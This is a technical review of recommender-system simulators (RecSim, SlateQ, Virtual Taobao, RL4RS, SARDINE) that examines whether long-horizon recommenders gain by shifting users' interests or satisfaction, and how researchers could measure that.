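A simulator's architecture can prevent results from influencing users even when its inputs are adequate. *Beyond States* (2026) simulates people using a search engine, and its models account for how many documents the user has already clicked. But when a simulated user searches again, the program takes the next query from the original session, so the earlier results cannot change what the user looks for next. Starting with real people's logged histories, as KuaiSim does in the version described in *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025), makes the initial users more realistic, but a learned model still generates their later responses.

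The logs also have to contain examples of the influence, and a myopic recommender might drop topic B before the fifth showing. Another problem is that an ordinary recommender shows B mostly to people who are already becoming interested in it, so a model may wrongly conclude that showing B created the interest. Taobao's random search policy avoided this second problem because its choices didn't depend on users' interests, but random choices rarely push a user toward one topic for long.

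A neural network makes predictions even for situations the logs never covered, so a policy that appears to steer simulated users may only be exploiting an error in the model. The same is true for models that learn from logs how preferences change, such as the one by Carroll and colleagues.

### RL4RS: a longer memory within the visit

*RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) is a later environment built from the logs of a shop inside a NetEase game, with about 149,000 users and 283 items. The user state contains 42 numbers describing the user, 64 summarising past clicks, and a record of the items recommended so far in the session. Each recommendation adds an item to this record but doesn't change the user's preferences.

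Stored preferences are therefore as fixed as in Virtual Taobao, but the simulated user's response to an item can depend on what came before it, over up to four pages of nine items each. This allows some influence within a session. For instance, an item may look better after several expensive ones. The simulator has no separate taste variable that would show a more lasting effect. It represents a user leaving only indirectly, by filling out short sessions with pages on which the user buys nothing.

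Wang and colleagues also ran a live test, which gives some idea of how far to trust the size of a simulated gain. The simulator they used for training correctly predicted whether a user would buy a given item 83% of the time, but its estimates of the reward from a page were off by 36 points on average, when a typical page's reward was 92. In simulation, the best policy on multi-page sessions scored 320 points per session, compared with 150 in the logs from the older supervised recommender. In a month of live testing, the same learning algorithm increased the value of sales by only 24% over a supervised recommender. Points and sales value are different measures, but the simulator seems to have greatly exaggerated the gain, even though it ranked the four methods in the live test correctly. Such an exaggeration could make steering users look profitable when it is not.

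## RecSim: interests that shift with consumption

A simulator learned from logs can reproduce only the influence that the logs contain. RecSim, which Google Research released in 2019, instead lets researchers specify how consuming an item changes a user, including whether it changes her tastes at all. Google supplied one environment in which interests never change and another in which each item a user consumes shifts her interest in its topic. Long-horizon recommenders beat myopic ones in the second environment, probably in part because they moved users towards topics that keep people watching. The published results do not show how much this contributed.

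### One step in RecSim

A RecSim environment has a document model, a user model, a choice model and a transition model. The document model generates items with features such as topic, length and quality, and the user model generates users with features such as interests, satisfaction and a time budget. The researcher decides which features the recommender and the user can each see. For example, a user might know a video's topic before choosing it but discover its quality only by watching. Ie and colleagues' RecSim paper divides each step of the loop described at the start into six operations. The simulator collects the user state and the candidate items, then sends the recommender the part it may see. It receives a slate, passes this to the choice model and gets back a response. Finally, it reports the response to the user model and the recommender, which may then update its policy.

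RecSim simulates one user at a time. When the user leaves, or the episode reaches its maximum length, it draws a new one. The bundled environments therefore cover single sessions and don't model how long a user takes to return.

The same loop can be written as the probability of everything the recommender sees and does over N steps:

p(o, c, A) = Σ_z p(z₀) p(A₀) p(c₀ | A₀, z₀) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ | zₜ) p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) p(Dₜ)

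Here z is the user state, o is what the recommender observes of it, c is the user's choice, A is the slate, D is the set of candidates, and H is everything the recommender has observed so far. Read from right to left, the factors in the product describe how the candidates are generated, the recommender picks a slate, the user chooses from it, her state changes, and the recommender observes part of the result. The sum runs over every sequence of user states that could have produced the same observations, because the recommender cannot tell them apart.

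The transition model, p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ), is the factor that matters for manipulation. If it always returns the previous state, the user never changes, which is the "vacuous" case mentioned earlier. If it depends only on zₜ₋₁, the user's interests drift regardless of what is recommended. The recommender can induce a preference shift only if the new interests depend on the slate Aₜ or the choice cₜ. A researcher can switch between these cases without changing the other factors. This is much harder in Virtual Taobao, where one neural network contains whatever influence it learned from the logs.

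Because of this freedom, results from one RecSim environment are weak evidence about another. Ie and colleagues provide their environments mainly as illustrations and advise against using them as benchmarks, except to study the specific phenomena they were built for. Google released a successor, RecSim NG, in 2021. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) cites the gap between simulation and real-world applications as a reason for it.

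### More clicks from users who never change

One of the illustrations is a latent-state bandit, in which each user has a fixed interest vector that the recommender cannot see. The recommender shows one item at a time, each on a single topic, and the chance of a click rises with the user's interest in the topic plus the item's quality. The recommender has to learn what the user likes by trying different topics.

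Ie and colleagues compared five recommenders in two versions of this environment. In the "high topic affinity" version, interest matters more to the user's choice than quality does. The greedy recommender knows the choice model but treats everyone as the average user. UCB1 is a standard bandit algorithm that favours topics with high click rates so far and adds a bonus for topics it has rarely tried. The other two learners use Q-learning, with either a table of values or a neural network. The click rates were:

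| Recommender | Low topic affinity | High topic affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.86% | 14.97% |
| Greedy, average user | 9.59% | 17.56% |
| Q-learning, table | 8.24% | 20.16% |
| Q-learning, neural network | 9.64% | 23.28% |
| UCB1 | 9.76% | 25.17% |

In the high-affinity version, UCB1 raised the click rate by about two-thirds over random recommendations by learning what each person already liked, without changing anyone's interests. In the low-affinity version, there was less to learn, and UCB1 barely beat the greedy recommender.

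Like RecoGym, this environment can serve as a control. A manipulation test based only on rising clicks would give a particularly convincing false alarm here, because the recommender that explores most deliberately gets the most clicks.

### A catalogue with good and bad topics

The environment with changing interests comes from the other 2019 paper, in which Ie and colleagues introduced SlateQ, a learning method for slate-based recommendation. Each item belongs to one of 20 topics. A user's interest in each topic lies between −1 and 1, and the simulator draws a new user's interests uniformly from that range. Average item quality is low in 14 of the topics, spread between −3 and 0, and high in the other six, spread between 0 and 3.

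At each step the simulator draws ten candidates, and the recommender shows three. The user chooses one or none of them by a rule like the multinomial logit, in which an item's utility is her interest in its topic. She can't see quality before she chooses, so it has no direct effect on her choice. The recommender observes every item's quality and the user's whole interest vector, so it doesn't need to explore to learn what she likes. This removes one reason, other than manipulation, that a long-horizon policy might outscore a myopic one.

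Quality matters because of the time budget. Each user starts a session with 200 units of time, which the recommender cannot see. An item takes 4 units, and a slate from which the user chooses nothing takes 0.5. After she consumes an item, she gets some time back, in proportion to her satisfaction S. The net cost of an item is

4 − (0.9/3.4) × 4 × S, or about 4 − 1.06S.

Satisfaction can be a mixture of interest and quality, but Ie and colleagues gave interest a weight of zero in their experiments, so S is the item's quality. An item of quality 3 uses up 0.8 units of the user's budget, one of quality 0 uses 4, and one of quality −3 uses 7.2. The session ends when the budget runs out, so a user who accepted an item from every slate would get through 68 items of quality 1 but only about 40 of quality −1.

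The reward is engagement, measured as the time spent on consumed items. Every item is 4 units long, so good and bad items give the same immediate reward. Good items leave the user more time for other items, so recommending them benefits a long-horizon policy but not a myopic one.

### Which way an interest moves

When a user consumes an item, her interest I in its topic changes. The paper prints the size of the change as

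Δ = (−y|I| + y) × (−I),

with y = 0.3. It adds Δ to the interest with probability (I + 1)/2 and subtracts it otherwise. Ie and colleagues explain that existing interests tend to grow stronger in whichever direction they already point, and that entrenched interests change less than neutral ones.

The formula does not fit that explanation when the interest is positive. At I = 0.5, Δ is (−0.15 + 0.3) × (−0.5) = −0.075, so the "positive" change, which has a 75% probability, would lower the interest to 0.425, towards zero. For a negative interest, the formula works as described. At I = −0.5, Δ is +0.075, and the simulator subtracts it with a 75% probability, giving −0.575.

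The explanation is the better guide to the direction of the shift. The paper calls Δ an absolute change, which suggests ignoring its sign. The interest at 0.5 then rises to 0.575 with probability 75% and falls to 0.425 with probability 25%. The RecSim paper also supports this reading by reporting that users' interests shift to higher-quality topics when the recommender succeeds, which would be hard to achieve if consuming a liked topic usually made it less appealing.

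The size of the step is less certain. The printed formula gives a step of zero for a neutral interest, although neutral interests are supposed to change most. Ie and colleagues also describe y as a fraction of the distance from the current interest to the extreme, which suggests a step of y(1 − |I|), or 0.15 at an interest of 0.5. The average changes under the three readings are:

| Interest before | Chance of a rise, as described | Formula as printed | Same size, direction as described | Step of y(1 − \|I\|), direction as described |
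|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −0.0375 | +0.0375 | +0.075 |

Anyone who uses the released environment should print a few updates from the code before interpreting a result, because whether a recommender can steer a user's interests depends on which reading of the formula the code follows. Under the formula as printed, a recommender would on average lower a user's interest in anything she consumed, while under either of the other readings it can strengthen a liking she already has.

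Even then, the recommender can't easily create an interest. A user who consumes something on a topic she dislikes will probably dislike that topic more afterwards. The recommender has the best chance of strengthening an interest in a high-quality topic that the user already likes a little. When initial interests are equally likely to be positive or negative, 98% of new users have a positive interest in at least one of the six high-quality topics.

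The rule also makes interests more extreme whatever the recommender does. Even under random slates, interest in topics that users consume and like tends towards 1, and interest in those they consume and dislike tends towards −1. Comparing final with initial interests would therefore show large shifts under every policy. To show steering, a researcher has to show that the long-horizon policy shifts interests towards high-quality topics more than random slates do.

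### SlateQ: valuing a slate through its items

Long-horizon learning is difficult with slates because there are so many possible slates. Even choosing three topics from 20 gives 1,140 combinations, and a learner that treats each as a separate action has to try them all in many different user states. SlateQ instead learns a value for each item and calculates a slate's value from those.

This requires two assumptions. The user consumes at most one item from each slate, and both the reward and the change in the user depend only on what she consumes, not on what else was on the slate. The long-run value of consuming item i in state s is then

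Q̄(s, i) = R(s, i) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, i) V(s′),

where R is the immediate reward, P is the probability that the user moves to state s′, and V is the expected total reward from there. The value of slate A is the average over what the user might choose:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i).

The choice model supplies the probabilities P(i | s, A), so only the item values remain to be learned. Under the assumption about influence, merely seeing an item, such as a headline the user scrolls past, has no effect on her, although Ie and colleagues accept that unread items might arouse curiosity in real life.

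An item's value includes the expected future reward V(s′), which depends on the user's interests after the item has influenced them. A learner that maximises Q̄ will therefore account for any gain from changing her interests, even though changing them is not an explicit objective.

The best slate may also leave out the item the user would be most likely to pick. In an example from the paper, item a has a choice weight of 2 and a long-run value of 0.8. Items b₁ and b₂ each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1, and choosing nothing has a weight of 1 and a value of 0. The slate with a and b₁ is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65. The slate with b₁ and b₂ is worth (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/3 ≈ 0.67, although the user is more likely to choose nothing from it. In this example, the recommender affects what the user consumes by withholding the item she would have preferred, without changing her preferences. In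 RecSim's environment, consumption also changes interests, so withholding an item can change those too.

Ie and colleagues show that the best slate can be found efficiently with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. They also tried two shortcuts, called top-k and greedy. Top-k picks the items with the highest weight times value. Greedy adds items one at a time, taking into account those already on the slate. In the example above, both shortcuts would pick item a first and miss the best slate.

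### What planning ahead gained

The main experiment compared long-horizon learners with a myopic recommender and with random slates. Some learners used Q-learning. Others used SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy that produced the data rather than of the best policy, so that acting on the estimates improves the old policy by one step. Ie and colleagues trained each for 300,000 steps without discounting and tested it on 5,000 simulated users. Selected results were:

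| Recommender | Average return | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.593 |
| Myopic, top-k slates | 166.3 | −0.543 |
| SARSA, greedy slates | 172.1 | −0.388 |
| Q-learning, optimal training, greedy slates | 173.8 | −0.341 |
| Q-learning, optimal training and slates | 174.6 | −0.306 |

The best long-horizon policy earned 5% more than the myopic one. Ie and colleagues report that the policy with a return of 173.8 achieved a 105.6% greater improvement than the myopic policy, which is correct but measures both gains from the random baseline. Its return was 4.5% higher than the myopic policy's.

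In a separate comparison, a version of SlateQ that used SARSA scored 170.7, against 164.2 for a learner that treated each whole slate as a single action and 160.6 for random slates. The whole-slate learner also took about six times as long to train. Another experiment changed the users' choice model to a cascade without adjusting the recommenders to match. The best long-horizon policy still scored about 2.4% higher, at 167.6 against 163.6.

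Google then tried SlateQ on YouTube. For three weeks, a small share of users received recommendations from a version based on SARSA, while the rest stayed on the existing myopic system. The two systems used the same input features and network structure, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the objective fairly well. Users of the new system had significantly more engagement time per session throughout the test. Ie and colleagues do not report whether those users' interests changed. The result is good evidence that planning ahead can increase engagement on a real service, but it doesn't show how.

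### How much of the gain came from changing users

Ie and colleagues clearly intended recommenders to change the users in their SlateQ environment. They made users' interests visible to the recommender to focus on how their methods "learn to influence user interests", and they describe a trade-off between spending some of a user's time now and moving her towards higher-quality topics. They present this as a benefit of planning ahead.

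The incentive is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose every slate has one item from a low-quality topic (quality −1) and one from a high-quality topic (quality 1), and choosing nothing has a utility of 0. If interests stayed fixed for a whole session, a budget of 200 units would buy the following:

| Interest in low-quality topic | Interest in high-quality topic | Slates with a choice | Time spent on items |
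|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 74% | 185 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 78% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 79% | 178 |

Raising the user's interest in the high-quality topic by 0.4 adds 11 units, or about 6%, to the recommender's total, although she sees the same slates. Raising her interest in the low-quality topic by the same amount lowers the total by 7 units, even though she accepts something from more slates.

A recommender can also move a user to the profitable taste within one session, which contains around 40 items. If each step equals the average change, moving an interest from 0.2 to 0.6 takes about six consumed items when the step is y(1 − |I|), and about 17 with the smaller step. The environment therefore meets the first two conditions for revealing a manipulation incentive, and learners that plan over a whole session without discounting should be able to meet the third.

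A long-horizon policy would beat a myopic one here even if interests never moved, so these results don't show that the 5% gain came from steering. The policy could choose higher-quality items from topics the user already liked, which would make the user's time budget run down more slowly. The published measures, return and quality, would rise whether or not the policy steered users.

A recommender could have gained a lot without steering users' interests. Random slates had an average quality of about −0.6, as one would expect if all topics were equally common. A recommender that ignored the user and always showed the three candidates from the best topics would offer items with an average quality of about 1.3, each using up about 2.7 units of time. Even if users chose something from only half of these slates, they would spend around 250 units on items per session, compared with 174.6 for the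 best learned policy. If the experiments used the printed settings, the learners missed most of this gain. The average quality of what their users consumed was still below zero.

Even so, steering likely contributed. The RecSim paper reports that users who start out interested in low-quality topics shift to better ones if the recommender learns which topics have greater long-term value. But neither paper reports the size of this shift or compares it with the shift under random slates, so nobody can calculate from them how much of the 5% it explains.

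### A later test with changing preferences

A bachelor's dissertation from Delft University of Technology might seem to offer more evidence. Pantea (2022), in *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built another RecSim environment and found that SlateQ beat whole-slate learning by 10.57% "in non-stationary environments". The figure is the average of SlateQ's leads in three settings, and users' preferences were fixed in one of them:

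| Setting | Whole-slate learning | SlateQ | SlateQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | 424.58 | 463.23 | 9.1% |
| Mild changes | 424.72 | 465.25 | 9.5% |
| Frequent, larger changes | 424.35 | 479.80 | 13.1% |

SlateQ was already 9.1% ahead when preferences couldn't change, so most of its advantage must come from something other than such changes, probably its easier learning problem. Whole-slate learning had hardly learned anything, since with fixed preferences it scored less than half a point above random slates, which scored 424.2.

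The lead grew when preferences changed more, which is consistent with steering, but three features of the design make that explanation doubtful. The simulator chose at random which three topics to update, so the recommender had little control over which tastes changed. The discount factor was 0.5, which gives a reward five steps away only 3% of the weight of an immediate one. Steering the earlier two-topic user is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above about 0.83. High quality also returned at most a fifth of the time an item took, compared with almost four-fifths for an item of quality 3 in the original environment.

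Pantea concludes that the learners behaved myopically and failed to guide users towards better items. Average quality stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 for SlateQ and the whole-slate learner in every setting. Each experiment used only three random seeds and there was no myopic baseline, so the results can't explain the larger lead under frequent changes. They show that a recommender may have very little incentive to change users' preferences, even in a simulator where those preferences can change.

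### What a researcher would have to record

RecSim's built-in metrics include total reward, episode length and some measures of diversity. To find out whether a recommender steers its users, a researcher would also have to save each user's interest vector at every step, along with the candidates, the slate and the user's choice. In the SlateQ environment this needs no special access, because the recommender already receives the interest vectors.

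Those records would show how far interests moved, but not whether moving them increased the recommender's reward. To test this, the researcher could train two long-horizon policies, the first with y = 0.3 and the second with y = 0, which freezes interests. Both would learn that good items lengthen sessions, but only the first could learn that changing users' interests increases reward. The researcher would then run both policies on the same users, with interests free to move. If the first policy shifted users further towards high-quality topics and also received more reward, the difference in reward would be a reasonable estimate of the gain from steering. RecSim suits this test because it can train a recommender under one transition model and evaluate it under another.

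It would be harder to tell whether the steering helped or manipulated the user. The researcher could value each session by the user's initial interests and again by her final ones. But the two values may differ, as they did for the earlier two-topic user, and the researcher couldn't determine from the records which should count.

Ie and colleagues can treat the shift as a success because they call the favoured topics high in quality. In their experiments, though, quality completely determines satisfaction, and satisfaction's only effect is to give the user more time to spend. If they had called quality "compulsiveness" instead, the program and its numerical results would be the same, but the recommender would be moving people towards material that they find hard to stop watching.

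To separate the two cases, the simulator would need to score each item on both how much it benefits the user and how much it prolongs the session. Some topics would have to score high on one and low on the other, and the reward would have to depend only on the time spent. The reward would then not explain why a recommender moved users towards beneficial topics that shortened the session. If it instead moved them towards topics that prolonged the session and did them no good, the record would show that it had gained at their expense.

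## Satisfaction and boredom: RecSim's chocolate-and-kale model and SARDINE

In the SlateQ environment, a recommender can change what a user likes. RecSim also includes a simpler environment in which tastes stay fixed and recommendations change only the user's satisfaction with the service. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the underlying model to study why reinforcement learners struggle with effects that build up slowly. In this model, even a perfect planner that maximises engagement keeps serving some material that lowers satisfaction. SARDINE, a later simulator, models boredom and has a separate setting that lets clicks change the user's interests.

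### Chocolate now, kale later

The recommender shows one item per step, and its reward is the user's engagement with that item, such as minutes watched. Chocolate items, by which Mladenov and colleagues mean "manipulative, provocative or distracting content", are engaging but reduce the user's satisfaction. Kale items are less engaging but increase it.

The user's past exposure is summarised by one number, p. After a kale item it becomes βp + 1, and after a chocolate item it becomes βp − 1. The constant β is between 0 and 1, so older items count for less. Satisfaction is

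s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp)),

where τ controls how strongly satisfaction responds to exposure. Expected engagement is s times the item's value.

The paper uses β = 0.9, τ = 0.25, and values of 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale. With these settings, p stays between −10 and 10. A user who sees only chocolate ends up with a satisfaction of 0.08 and an engagement of 0.61 per step. A user who sees only kale ends up with a satisfaction of 0.92 and an engagement of 1.85 per step. A myopic policy always serves chocolate, because 8s is more than 2s at any satisfaction s, so its engagement falls to 0.61 per step.

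A mixture does better than either. If a fraction c of items are chocolate, p averages 10(1 − 2c). Treating p as constant at this average gives an engagement of about (2 + 6c)/(1 + e^(−2.5(1 − 2c))) per step:

| Share of chocolate | Satisfaction | Engagement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 2.62 |
| 33% | 0.70 | 2.79 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.61 |

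The best mixture is about one-third chocolate. The order also matters slightly. Repeating two kale items and then one chocolate item earns 2.86 per step, because the chocolate comes when satisfaction is highest.

The best policy includes chocolate because, for a user who has long seen only kale, replacing one kale item with chocolate raises engagement by 5.5 immediately and lowers it by only about 0.8 in total over later steps of kale. For a user who has seen only chocolate, replacing one chocolate item with kale lowers engagement by 0.46 immediately but adds about 3.1 to later engagement with chocolate. A recommender that maximises engagement therefore uses kale to restore satisfaction when it is low and chocolate to exploit it when it is high. Mladenov and colleagues find the same pattern when they compute the long-run value of each item, with chocolate's value exceeding kale's only above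 a certain level of satisfaction.

The figures in the table are long-run averages without discounting, so they describe the most patient recommender possible. Patience cuts the share of chocolate from 100% to about a third, but no further. The best policy would contain no chocolate only if the value of chocolate fell from 8 to below about 2.8.

The best policy for engagement also leaves the user's satisfaction at 0.70, although 0.92 is attainable. Agarwal et al. (2024) discuss a psychological explanation for such gaps, in which an impulsive system driven by short-term satisfaction produces much of people's engagement, while a slower system pursues their long-term goals. The chocolate-and-kale model has no separate variable for those goals, so it can show that satisfaction is lower than it could be, but not how much this matters to the user.

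### Why the delayed effect is hard to learn

The model was a response to evidence from live services. Mladenov and colleagues cite experiments by Hohnhold and colleagues in which changes to the quality and number of ads altered how readily people clicked over a period of months. Wilhelm and colleagues saw similarly slow changes in engagement when YouTube diversified its recommendations. Such effects can develop over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, so a single recommendation barely influences them. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty with return visits, which are rare and only weakly connected to any one recommendation.

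A learner in this model has to estimate the long-run value of serving chocolate or kale at each level of satisfaction. The gap between the best action and the second-best, called the advantage, can be very small because an item's immediate and delayed effects nearly cancel. At a satisfaction of 0.70, chocolate immediately produces 4.2 more engagement than kale. It also leaves p two points lower than kale would, a difference that shrinks by a tenth at each step and reduces later engagement by about 4.2. A policy that yields 2.8 per step has a total value of 56 when γ is 0.95 and 280 when γ is 0.99, so the learner has to detect a small difference between two large numbers.

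The learner also has to do this without seeing satisfaction directly. In one test, Mladenov and colleagues gave it satisfaction readings with random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.3. If true satisfaction is 0.5, one kale item raises it to 0.56 and one chocolate item lowers it to 0.44, so the errors are much larger than the effect of one item. Over ten training runs, the estimated values of chocolate and kale were almost indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were very poor.

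More data would not solve this problem. When the reading is 0.5, true satisfaction might be 0.3 or 0.7, so the learner's estimate averages over users who need different treatment. Planning further ahead can make the estimates worse. The paper's upper bound on their error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 25.

### Advantage amplification

Mladenov and colleagues propose action aggregation, which makes the learner commit to an action for several steps. If kale is slightly better than chocolate at each of the next five steps, the advantage of five kale items in a row over five chocolate items is nearly five times the advantage of one kale item over one chocolate item. The error in estimating the user's satisfaction stays the same, so it is less likely to reverse the ranking. Mladenov and colleagues call this advantage amplification.

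The cost is that the recommender reacts more slowly. If A is the advantage of a single action, the advantage of an action held for k steps is at least

A(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − 2L(γ + 2γ² + … + kγᵏ) − 2kL/(1 − γ),

provided that A is at least 2kL. Here L is the most that the long-run value of an action can change from one step to the next. With k = 5 and γ = 0.95, this comes to about 4.5A − 225L. The formula therefore guarantees amplification only when L is less than about A/64, which means that the user's state has to change very slowly.

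The loss can be much smaller than the formula allows. In the chocolate-and-kale model, serving ten kale items followed by five chocolate items, which fits a five-step commitment, earns 2.76 per step. That is about 3% less than the 2.86 from two kale items and one chocolate.

The second method subtracts a fictitious penalty from the reward whenever the recommender switches between chocolate and kale. The recommender then repeats an action until the gain from switching exceeds the penalty. This is more flexible than a fixed commitment because the recommender can still respond to a sudden large change.

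To test both methods, Mladenov and colleagues trained ten Q-learning policies in each setting for 30,000 steps with random actions, and varied the size of the errors in the satisfaction readings. Holding actions for three or five steps improved performance greatly, nearly doubling it when γ was 0.99. Switching penalties of 1, 2 or 3 helped less, and according to the extended version of the paper, policies with too large a penalty did worse than those with none.

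The authors suspect that aggregation also helped by producing better training data, and the arithmetic supports this. When the recommender picks each item at random, satisfaction mostly stays between about 0.36 and 0.64. When it repeats each random choice five times, satisfaction at the end of a block typically ranges from about 0.22 to 0.78. The learner therefore sees more of the very satisfied and very dissatisfied users, for whom the choice matters most. Because this better data may account for some of the improvement, the experiment doesn't show how much came from amplification.

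The simulated users also respond much faster than the real ones who inspired the model. With β = 0.9, the effect of an item on p halves in fewer than seven steps, whereas changes in the live experiments took months. The results are good evidence that aggregation helps with noisy readings, but weaker evidence that it would work over tens of thousands of steps.

Aggregation could also help a learner discover how to change preferences. The two-topic user described earlier acquires a taste for topic B after five showings. A recommender that commits to B for five steps triggers this change with a single decision, so even a learner that explores at random will find it quickly. A manipulation test that uses only one-step learners could miss an incentive that a learner that commits for several steps would exploit.

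### How RecSim's version differs

The version that Ie and colleagues describe in the RecSim paper has the same trade-off but different details:

| | Main model in the 2019 paper | RecSim's version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Chocolate or kale | Any mixture, from 0 (chocolate) to 1 (kale) |
| Change in satisfaction | Fixed by the item shown | Partly random |
| Engagement | For example, normally distributed | Log-normally distributed |

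The logarithm of a log-normal variable is normally distributed, so the paper's parameters can't be used unchanged as log-normal parameters. If a researcher entered 8 and 2 as the log-normal means, chocolate could be up to about 400 times as engaging as kale, instead of four times, and the best mixture would be quite different from one-third chocolate.

notebook.community's *RecSim Developing an Environment*, a copy of RecSim's tutorial, calls chocolate items "regretful" and kale items "nutritious". As with "quality" in the SlateQ environment, these labels don't affect the simulation, in which nobody regrets anything. RecSim also provides action aggregation and switching penalties as a layer that researchers can add to any recommender.

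Mladenov and colleagues ran a second experiment with mixed items. At each step the simulator draws seven items that resemble the last one the user consumed, and the recommender steers the user towards a target mixture. Aggregation again helped by a similar amount. The user's consumption can drift far because each choice affects which items are available next. A researcher who looked only at consumption might conclude that the user's taste had changed, although the model has no taste that can change.

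### SARDINE: users who get bored

Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024) designed SARDINE so that researchers could study one effect at a time. They had found this difficult in RecSim, where several parameters often control the same aspect of behaviour.

SARDINE's standard setup has 1,000 items, ten topics, and sessions of 100 steps. Each session has a new user, whose interest vector covers three to five topics. The simulator scores each item by taking the dot product of its topic vector and the user's interest vector. The chance of a click rises steeply around a score of 0.65. A user shown a single item will click it 99% of the time if it scores 0.70, but less than 1% of the time if it scores 0.60.

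Boredom depends on the user's recent clicks. The simulator counts how many of up to ten clicks from the last five steps were on items with the same main topic. If the count passes five, the user becomes bored for five steps. In one version of the rule, the user loses interest only in the overexposed topic. In the other, all interests fall to zero, so the user clicks nothing until the boredom ends. Deffayet and colleagues use the second version in their experiments and describe it as leaving the platform and coming back, although the absence always lasts five steps and doesn't depend on how the user was treated. In KuaiSim, by contrast, a patience variable helps determine when a user leaves.

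The paper says boredom requires "more than" five clicks on a topic. But with one item per step, a user can click at most five items in five steps, so they could never become bored. The reported results make sense only if five clicks are enough.

One experiment compared four recommenders, including one that chose items at random, each showing one item at a time to users who could become bored. The greedy oracle knows the user's current interests and always shows the best-matching item. Without boredom it gets 100 clicks in 100 steps, but with boredom it gets about 50, and the user spends the other 50 steps bored. This fits a cycle of getting five clicks and then losing the user for five steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, reached nearly 70 clicks after 50,000 training steps, with far fewer bored steps. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did worse than the greedy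 oracle.

SAC gave up some immediate clicks to avoid boring the user and got more clicks overall. Boredom, like satisfaction in the chocolate-and-kale model, is a temporary state that affects how much the user clicks. A user who likes two topics equally could click at every step if the recommender alternated between them, so SAC probably missed much of the possible gain.

### Can SARDINE's users acquire new tastes?

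SARDINE also has a setting that lets clicks change the user's interest vector. After each step with at least one click, the vector e becomes

ωe + (1 − ω)m,

where m is the average topic vector of the clicked items. Setting ω to 1 switches this influence off. The experiment above used ω = 0.95, which moves the user's interests 5% of the way towards each clicked item. If the user kept clicking similar items, their topics would account for about half of her interest vector after 14 clicks. Unlike boredom, this change doesn't wear off, although it lasts only until the session ends and a new user arrives.

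This is enough for a recommender to create new tastes. Suppose a user likes only topic 1, so her interest vector is (1, 0). An item with the vector (0.5, 0.87) scores 0.5, and she would almost certainly not click it. The recommender could first show her items with the vector (0.70, 0.71), which score 0.70 and nearly always get a click. After ten such clicks, her interests are about (0.88, 0.29), and the item she would have ignored now scores 0.69. She clicks it about 98% of the time. (The clicks would have to be spaced out to avoid boredom.)

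When boredom and influence are both switched off in SARDINE, the greedy oracle gets a click at every step, so changing the user's interests could not get it more clicks. Once boredom is switched on, a recommender might get more clicks by giving the user a second strong interest to alternate with the first. SARDINE can therefore contain an incentive to change preferences, but the size of that incentive depends on how hard it already is to keep the user from getting bored.

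Deffayet and colleagues did not test whether their recommenders exploited such an incentive, but they did vary ω from 1.0 down to 0.85 while recommending slates of ten items. Stronger influence (lower ω) made it harder for every method to get clicks, and none of the learners beat the greedy oracle when ω was 0.9 or lower. The learners evidently did not benefit from users' susceptibility, but this is weak evidence that there was nothing to gain. Their discount factor was 0.8, which gives a reward five steps away 33% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 14 steps away only 4%. This horizon is long enough to make boredom worth avoiding, but probably too short to make gradually changing users' tastes worthwhile.

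Of the nine environments supplied with SARDINE, some have neither boredom nor influence, some have only boredom, and some have both. Comparing those with both effects to those with only boredom shows what influence adds. None has influence alone, so researchers who want to study changing tastes in isolation would have to configure an environment themselves.

### Exploiting satisfaction and changing preferences

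A recommender that raises satisfaction to get more engagement later has a manipulation incentive under the definition given earlier, which covers any internal state. This differs from an incentive to change preferences, and the two are easy to tell apart in the chocolate-and-kale model. A user with a satisfaction of 0.92 has an engagement of 7.4 with chocolate and 1.85 with kale. At a satisfaction of 0.08, the figures are 0.61 and 0.15. Engagement falls by more than 90%, but chocolate remains four times as engaging as kale. No sequence of recommendations can change this ratio, so no recommender can make the user prefer kale or strengthen her preference for chocolate.

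The same test works for a multinomial logit choice model if satisfaction changes every item's utility equally. The user then becomes more or less likely to choose nothing, but the relative chances of choosing any two items stay the same. If those relative chances change when the user sees the same slate under the same conditions, something other than satisfaction has changed.

A simulator with a satisfaction variable can therefore reveal whether a recommender exhausts its users, maintains them at a profitable level or helps them recover. The simulation has to run long enough, because the same policy can do all three. Suppose a recommender switches from kale to chocolate once satisfaction reaches 0.70. If it starts with a user who has seen only chocolate, it will serve eleven kale items in a row before the first chocolate, so a ten-step test would show only the recovery.

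Boredom requires more care in SARDINE because it temporarily overwrites the interest vector. Comparing a user's interests before a session with those during a bored spell would show that the user's preferences had vanished, even with ω set to 1. To measure a lasting change, a researcher has to wait until the boredom wears off, then compare the interest vector with that of the same initial user under a baseline recommender.

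## RecSim NG: populations, hidden state and content providers

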